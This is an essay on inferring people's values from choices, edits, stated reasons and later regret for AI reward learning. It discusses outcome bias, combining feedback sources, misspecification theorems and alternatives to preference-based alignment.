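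It might also reduce outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey demonstrated this bias in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), using five studies in which students judged other people's medical decisions and gambles. The students had all the relevant information the decision-makers had, but still rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the result was good. Those who were asked said that the result shouldn't count. An annotator who knows that a patient stopped treatment may therefore mark down a reply that was right to send.

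A developer must also choose when to ask for the person's rating. The frank reply might cause a terrible evening but lead to a well-planned final year. The same person could give opposite ratings after a simulation that ends that night and one that ends a year later, even though neither simulation contains a factual error.

### Regretting an hour on the phone

Media use offers many examples of people regretting what they repeatedly choose to do. In *Reflect, not Regret* (2021), Cho, Choi and colleagues combined a week of phone logs with surveys and interviews of 29 Android users. How likely people were to regret using an app depended on which feature they used. Some had opened an app for a particular purpose and been sidetracked by recommended posts, while others had kept watching short videos for just a bit longer. When deciding whether they regretted using a feature, they considered what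 they had got out of it and what else they could have done with the time.

A recommender system that treats every extra minute of use as a preference would miss the user's later regret. But the later judgment has its own bias. Someone looking back in the morning no longer feels how tired they were the night before, and may say they regret the extra hour because they think they should.

Choices made in advance are a useful check on regret, because they can't be a reaction to how things turned out. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) found that letting people set limits on their future screen time substantially reduced their use. If someone sets a limit on Monday, breaks it on Tuesday and regrets that on Wednesday, two of the three judgments agree, which makes it more plausible that Tuesday's scrolling was a lapse. But those two judgments might count for less, because the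 person made them without having to get through Tuesday evening.

### Why the later judgment might not have authority

Many economists give reflective judgments priority. Itzhak Gilboa, whom Dietrich and colleagues discuss, calls behaviour rational for a person if they don't wish to change it after seeing it analysed. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) apply a similar idea in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They show people inconsistencies in their answers about hypothetical investments, let them reconsider, and treat the revised answers as a better measure of the preferences that should guide advice or policy. This method is appealing because people, rather than the economist, decide what was wrong with their first answers.

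The experiments on Allais's gambles show one weakness of relying on people's revised choices. Whoever chooses the arguments people hear can influence what they decide, so two people with the same initial preferences might end up with different ones. Klingefjord and colleagues' stories about people becoming wiser raised a similar worry. It would be fairer to present the best case for both choices and check later whether people still agree with their revised answer.

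A person's satisfaction can also be a product of the choice. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman observes that we often choose something because we expect to be glad we did. This is often sensible, as when she stayed in to work on a paper because she would be glad of it the next day. But the reasoning can fail. A teenager who has a baby may later be glad she did, because she loves her child and can't wish for a life without them. Her gladness is reasonable, but it doesn't show that having a baby at that age was the better choice.

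The same problem could affect a chatbot that advises people on where to live. Someone who follows its advice to move may be glad a year later because of the friends they have made, but might have been just as glad if they had stayed. High ratings in hindsight would then show that people adapt to new places, not that the advice was good. The problem matters less for a television without 8K resolution, because a buyer who needs 8K still can't use it a year later.

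Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden raise a more basic objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that economists who try to correct people's choices for errors picture each person as a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a faulty psychology. Consider someone who takes cake when the cafeteria displays it prominently and fruit when it doesn't. He may have no false beliefs and have made no mistake in reasoning. Giving him unlimited intelligence, attention and self-control would not settle which he really prefers, so there may be no hidden preference to recover.

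Dietrich and colleagues add that a clear inconsistency doesn't show which choice was the error. If someone picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, at least one choice has to change for their preferences to be transitive. To know which one was wrong, we would need evidence that something went wrong when they made it. Dietrich and colleagues think Savage could coherently say he had corrected an error, because he reasoned his way to a preference he accepted. That doesn't entitle an economist or a developer to make the same correction for someone who hasn't gone through that reasoning and accepted the result.

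In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Bernheim and Rangel propose a way to rank options without deciding which judgment is the true one. They count one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the circumstances. If the choices conflict, the options stay unranked. Savage chose Gamble 4 at lunch and Gamble 3 later, so neither ranks above the other, but Gamble 1 still ranks above Gamble 2. If we also assume expected utility, the ranking of Gambles 1 and 2 implies that Gamble 3 is better than Gamble 4, which matches Savage's later choice. Allais would reject that assumption, and without it Gambles 3 and 4 remain unranked.

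Leaving options unranked is cautious but can give a developer very few rankings to use, especially if people's choices vary with mood and wording. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow some choices to be set aside when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. A developer could discard the shopper's purchase under this rule, because she was wrong about the television, and the annotator's click on C if she meant to click D.

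If the annotator's father has fallen ill and she now cares more about comfort, the rule gives no reason to discard either judgment, because she understood the replies both times. A chatbot answering her tomorrow should probably go by what she values now. But if her old choice of C is one of thousands used to train a model for everyone, replacing it with D would remove the judgment of someone who hadn't yet been through her father's illness, and many of the model's users haven't been through anything like it either.

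## How far do these sources together narrow the range of possible values?

A developer has to express a choice, an edit, a reason and a later regret in the same terms before combining them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* makes this possible by treating feedback as a choice from a set of options. For example, someone who turns a robot off has chosen for it to stop where it is instead of carrying on.

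### Every response as a choice

The developer first writes down $\mathcal{C}$, the set of things the person could have done, and then links each option $c$ to the outcome it stands for, $\psi(c)$. If $v$ is the worth of an outcome to the person, the chance of choosing $c$ is

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta v(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta v(\psi(c'))}}$$

where $\beta$ is higher for people who choose more reliably. With two replies and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry model. For someone who never makes mistakes, it becomes a constraint: the outcome they chose is worth at least as much to them as every alternative.

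| Feedback | What the annotator chose from | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two replies | The reply she picked |
| Edit | Every version she could have written | Her version, minus the effort of writing it |
| Stated reason | Every reason she could have given | The replies that fit the reason |
| Retrospective judgment | Keeping her old choice or changing it | The reply she now wants |

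The effort in the second row and all of the last row are additions to the paper's list, but they fit the same formula.

How much we can infer about people's values from their instructions and feedback depends heavily on knowing what else they could have said or done. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. People also reward and punish a robot according to what they expected of it, so a thumbs-down may mean that a reply was worse than expected rather than bad. And if an annotator rejected a reply when they could have edited it, perhaps no small edit would have fixed it.

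Disagreement has to be handled differently because it comes from several people. An annotator who firmly prefers the frank, brief reply C to the detailed, evasive reply D has $w_f > w_d$, and one who firmly prefers D has $w_f < w_d$. No single pair of weights satisfies both constraints, even though both response models may be right, so the developer has to keep a separate feasible set for each person, or at least for each group.

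### What remains after combining

Lazzati and Metelli combine sources about one person by keeping only the value functions that lie in every feasible set. The resulting set can't be larger than any of the sets that went into it, and it contains the person's actual values if every response model is right.

Combining sources may not narrow the range of possible values by much. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each resolves something the other doesn't. But they add that most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, and suggest collecting data from several.

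The running example shows how a source can be redundant. The annotator chose reply A, which is frank and detailed, over reply B, which is neither, so $w_f + w_d > 0$. She also cut the detail from A, so $w_d \le -c$, where $c$ is the effort of the edit. Together these imply $w_f > c$, so the cautious reading of her stated reason, $w_f > 0$, doesn't narrow the range further.

Whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on what the developer has to decide. Lazzati and Metelli measure it by

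$$\min_{x} \; \max_{v \in \mathcal{F}} \; \text{loss}(v, x)$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the combined feasible set and $x$ is a decision. The result is the loss in the worst case of the safest decision, and it measures how much information is missing.

Suppose both weights lie between −2 and 2, and $c = 0.5$. The developer must decide whether to send A or C and, separately, whether to send C or a new reply E, which is twice as frank and twice as detailed as A. E is worth more than C if $w_f + 2w_d > 0$.

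| What the developer knows | Worst-case loss, A or C | Worst-case loss, C or E |
|---|---|---|
| She chose A over B | 2 | 2 |
| And said "because it was frank" | 2 | 2 |
| And cut the detail from A | 0 | 1 |

With all three pieces of data, the developer can safely send C instead of A. The data don't settle whether to send E, because she might value its extra frankness more than she dislikes its extra detail. Asking her to compare C with E would settle that, and would probably help more than getting another reason for the old choice.

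In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a simulated person, Alice, values balls, squares and triangles along a road. The system had to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left. The true answer was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, all consistent with her values, the answer could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so the system couldn't be sure which route she preferred. The safest estimate was the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. A system that arbitrarily picked one of the value functions fitting the feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

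The measure is pessimistic because it gives an unlikely candidate as much influence as a likely one. In Alice's case, the midpoint was off by only 0.19. The measure can also be too optimistic, because its guarantee holds only if her values are in the feasible set, and one wrong response model can exclude them.

### When no values fit

Under the stronger reading of the annotator's reason, anything she didn't mention is irrelevant to her, so $w_d = 0$. But her edit gives $w_d \le -0.5$. No weights satisfy both, so at least one assumption is wrong.

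The contradiction doesn't show which one. She may have left her dislike of detail out of her reason because she was explaining what was good about A. She may have cut the detail because an editor had asked for shorter replies. Or she may have cut the paragraph because it was condescending, which the developer has no feature for. Each explanation suggests a different follow-up. If she reliably prefers C to A when nobody has asked for brevity, the stronger reading of her reason looks wrong. If she is indifferent between them, the developer should look again at why she made the edit.

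In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) study what a system should do before it knows the answer. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may mention toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. A system that learns from her words may be confident that she wants toast, while one that learns from her actions may be confident that she wants cake, so at least one of them would be confident and wrong.

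Multiplying the probabilities from each source is the usual way to combine evidence, but it works badly here. Suppose the annotator's reason implies that $w_d$ is about 0 and her edit implies that it is about −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both estimates follow a normal distribution, multiplying them gives −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.07. The developer is now more confident about $w_d$ than before, even though the new estimate is five of the original standard deviations from each source's estimate. The developer won't notice the problem from this calculation without also checking how improbable the combined data were.

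Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend becoming less certain instead. Suppose Alice asks an assistant for the shortest flight but usually buys cheap ones, and the options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Each flight is best under some trade-off between price and time, so the assistant should treat all four as possible choices and ask her. This caution means the assistant can do less without asking.

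### Errors that several sources share

A conflict between sources at least shows that something is wrong, but sources can also agree because they share an error. Suppose the instructions ask for the more "helpful" reply, and the annotator takes that to mean the more informative one. She picks D over the franker C, says "because it has more detail", and adds detail to C when allowed to edit it. A week later, she stands by all of this. Her choice, reason, correction and lack of regret all suggest that she thinks detail matters more than frankness for ill people, but if someone asked her what the patient ought to hear, she might choose C.

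Multiplying probabilities assumes that the sources are independent once we know the person's values. Suppose each source is right 80% of the time. If three independent sources agree on one of two equally likely conclusions, that conclusion is right 98% of the time. If all three depend on the same reading of one word, it is right only 80% of the time, the same as for a single source.

The sources are likely to share errors because they are often closely connected. In CoVal, participants ranked the replies before rating the criteria, and some of Wu's participants praised a reply because a web page told them they had picked it. The problem is worse if a language model writes the reason based on the choice. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) makes a similar point about personal archives: copying a claim through five summaries need not create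 five original sources, and even separate sources can be correlated.

The cautious method for handling conflicts doesn't help when the sources share an error. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a system to act without asking when both sources recommend the same behaviour, and they acknowledge that this is a problem if both recommend something undesirable. To expose a shared error, a developer has to change whatever the sources have in common, for example by rewording the instructions or correcting a false belief.

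### How accurate do the response models have to be?

Every response model will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether small errors do only a little harm. Hong and colleagues offer an encouraging bound, under which the error in the inferred reward shrinks with the error in the human model. They also tested it with data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate them, then tried to infer the pad's position from the model's behaviour. They first assumed near-perfect play, then adjusted that assumption step by step towards how the people really played. The inferred position became more accurate as the assumption improved, and no small error in the assumption caused a large error in the result.

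That is reassuring about the game, but the game had only one number to infer. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion by allowing almost any reward function. They also measure error differently, by comparing how two reward functions rank possible behaviours, with 0 for the same ranking and 1 for the greatest possible difference. Comparing the rewards themselves would be misleading, because doubling every reward changes the numbers but not which behaviour is best, while reversing the sign of very small rewards barely changes the numbers but makes the best behaviour the worst.

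They prove that, by this measure, no response model in which behaviour changes continuously with rewards can guarantee an error below 1, however small the difference between the real behaviour and the model's prediction. This can happen when preferences are weak. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who prefers A to B by 0.001 points picks A 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks A 49.975% of the time, so a tiny error in the predicted rate is enough to mistake one person for the other. A chatbot that made this mistake would do either person little harm, so this part of the result is less alarming than it sounds.

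The result about discounting is harder to dismiss. Suppose we assume that someone values a reward one step later at 90% of its worth now. If entering a room gains 90 points and leaving it one step later loses 100, the visit is worth $90 - 0.9 \times 100 = 0$. We could add any multiple of these rewards to the person's inferred values without changing the behaviour we predict. But if the true rate is 91%, each visit is worth −1, and with rewards a million times larger it is worth −1 million. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, the error in the inferred values is no longer guaranteed to be below 0.5 on their scale. The same is true of any error about what the person's actions lead to.

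These theorems show what can go wrong but don't establish how often it does. The room example needs enormous rewards that happen to cancel out, and a developer could exclude such values in advance. Hong and colleagues similarly left only one number unknown. In their setting, the effect of a wrong discount rate on the human model grows at most in proportion to the mistake. The encouraging result therefore depends heavily on assumptions about what people can value. Skalse and Abate agree that such restrictions may help, but the restricted set has to contain the person's real values.

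Some errors aren't dangerous. Skalse and Abate note that misjudging how reliably people choose, the $\beta$ in the formula, doesn't change the ranking of behaviours. If we think the annotator is more consistent than she is, we underestimate all her weights by the same factor. But when a developer combines sources, overestimating the reliability of the annotator's reasons but not her edits gives the reasons too much influence, which can change the ranking.

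*Human irrationality* compared simulated people with various biases and found that wrongly assuming they made only random errors made inferences about their values far less accurate than the biases did. One simulated person plans only a few steps ahead, so they walk to a nearby reward and miss a better one farther away. A learner that assumes random errors infers that the person values the nearby reward almost as much. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* suggests that developers who can't avoid a wrong assumption may be able to choose a less harmful one.

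### Do people's reports escape the theorem?

All of this assumes that people's responses are connected to their values in roughly the way we think they are. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't establish this. Asking people what they value and which choices they regret doesn't get around the theorem, because a policy in the theorem covers everything a person would do in every situation, including what they would say. The annotator's four kinds of feedback therefore fit the opposite of her values too.

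| What the annotator does | If she likes frankness and dislikes detail | If she dislikes frankness and likes detail |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A over B | Picks the reply she prefers | Picks the reply she likes less |
| Cuts the detail from A | Improves the reply | Makes it worse |
| Says "because it was frank" | Names what counted in its favour | Names what counted against it |
| Later stands by her choice | Recognises a good choice | Mistakes a bad choice for a good one |

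The last column is absurd, but no further answer from her could refute it. If we asked whether she was getting everything backwards, she would say no, and so would someone who was. We can exclude that column only by treating at least some of what she does or says as a reliable guide to her values.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest a less arbitrary way to exclude it, which is to assume that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort (resource rationality). Someone who falls back on habit under time pressure, for example, may be avoiding the effort of planning. This assumption limits the kinds of mistake we can attribute to people and gives more weight to decisions they thought about for longer. It makes the last column of the table implausible, because getting everything backwards saves no effort.

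Like the assumption that people are nearly rational, resource rationality doesn't rule out an annotator who values making exactly these choices and statements, unless we also limit what people can value. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered resource rationality, and thought it would be extremely difficult to apply in practice. It is still a normative assumption, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present it as one. They say it is appealing partly because it tries to make sense of people as rational creatures.

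The best argument that such a premise is modest is that, to reject the last column, we only have to accept that the annotator's considered statements are right more often than they are backwards. Everyone relies on this when they ask a friend what they would like for dinner. The premise doesn't mention frankness, detail or how much of one she would give up for the other, so most of what we learn about these comes from the data. Shah and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this, since starting from the assumption that people plan almost optimally was enough to recover most of the available reward.

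We can also infer many of a person's values from a few others. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in their bedroom, although he has never seen them near one, because a scorpion would threaten their health. Suppose avoiding the flu is worth 10 points to Miriam, and she believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. The vaccine is then worth $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ points to her. If we accept what she says about a few basic matters, we can work out what she would want in situations nobody has asked her about.

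The strongest argument that the conclusion depends entirely on the premise rests on the same simulations, in which the learner recovered almost nothing without that premise. The structure of people's values doesn't help either. If Miriam valued having the flu at 10 points, the vaccine would be worth −2 to her, and the two values would be just as consistent with each other. Every narrowing of the feasible set therefore depends on a premise that the data can't support.

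The premise that people are usually right about what they want also helps least where we most need it, when their words and actions conflict. If Alice says she wants toast but eats cake, the premise doesn't settle whether to believe her words or her actions. The same data give toast if we treat her words as authoritative and cake if we treat her actions as authoritative. We can't simply ask her which to trust, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, people's assessments of their own values can depend on the order of the questions, and people partly overlook their own biases. Her later judgment doesn't settle it either, unless we have already decided that later judgments have authority.

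Each case seems right, but about different values. When a person's choices, edits, reasons and later judgments all suggest the same value, and we have checked for a shared error, we need only a weak premise to conclude that the person holds the value they appear to hold. When the sources conflict, the conclusion depends largely on which source we assume we should trust.

### Are preferences the right thing to look for?

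The discussion so far has assumed that some value function fits the data, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt. A preference only ranks one option above another and doesn't include the reason for the ranking. They think people construct preferences from reasons and from richer concepts such as honesty or health, so a list of preferences is a poor guide to what someone would want in a new situation.

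Sometimes a person's reasons don't settle which of two options is better. One example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If the options were exactly equal, adding $100 to one would make it better, but for many people it wouldn't. A value function that gives each option a single number can represent two options as equal, but it can't represent them as neither equal nor better or worse than each other.

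If the annotator feels that way about frankness and comfort, the feasible set contains no correct answer, however much data the developer collects. Her reason and her edit might then conflict because the developer is wrongly looking for one pair of weights, even if both response models are right about how she responds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling such decisions in three stages, in which people evaluate the options by each relevant value separately, weigh those values against one another as far as they can in that context, and then decide.

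They still think reward learning is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. They object to making preferences the target for a general assistant because preferences change, sometimes as people adapt to oppressive or addictive conditions, and some are unacceptable. Even a complete and accurate record of people's preferences would not settle which ones the assistant should serve.

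Their alternative is to align each AI system with standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. For a general assistant, the standard is what a good assistant would do. This fits some existing data better than the usual interpretation. When developers ask annotators how well a reply follows the instructions, they are asking whether it is a good assistant's reply, not whether it is best for the annotator all things considered.

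Response models are still needed when annotators are asked what a good assistant should do rather than what they want for themselves. Patients, relatives and doctors may disagree about what a good assistant owes a seriously ill person, misunderstand the question or change their minds, and someone has to decide who takes part and which objections count. But the new question changes what a response is evidence of. An annotator who would rather not hear a frank prognosis herself may still think a good assistant should give one to a patient who asks. She can therefore choose A, the frank answer, despite her own dislike of frankness. A developer who wants to know what the assistant should do would learn more from asking her about the assistant than about herself.
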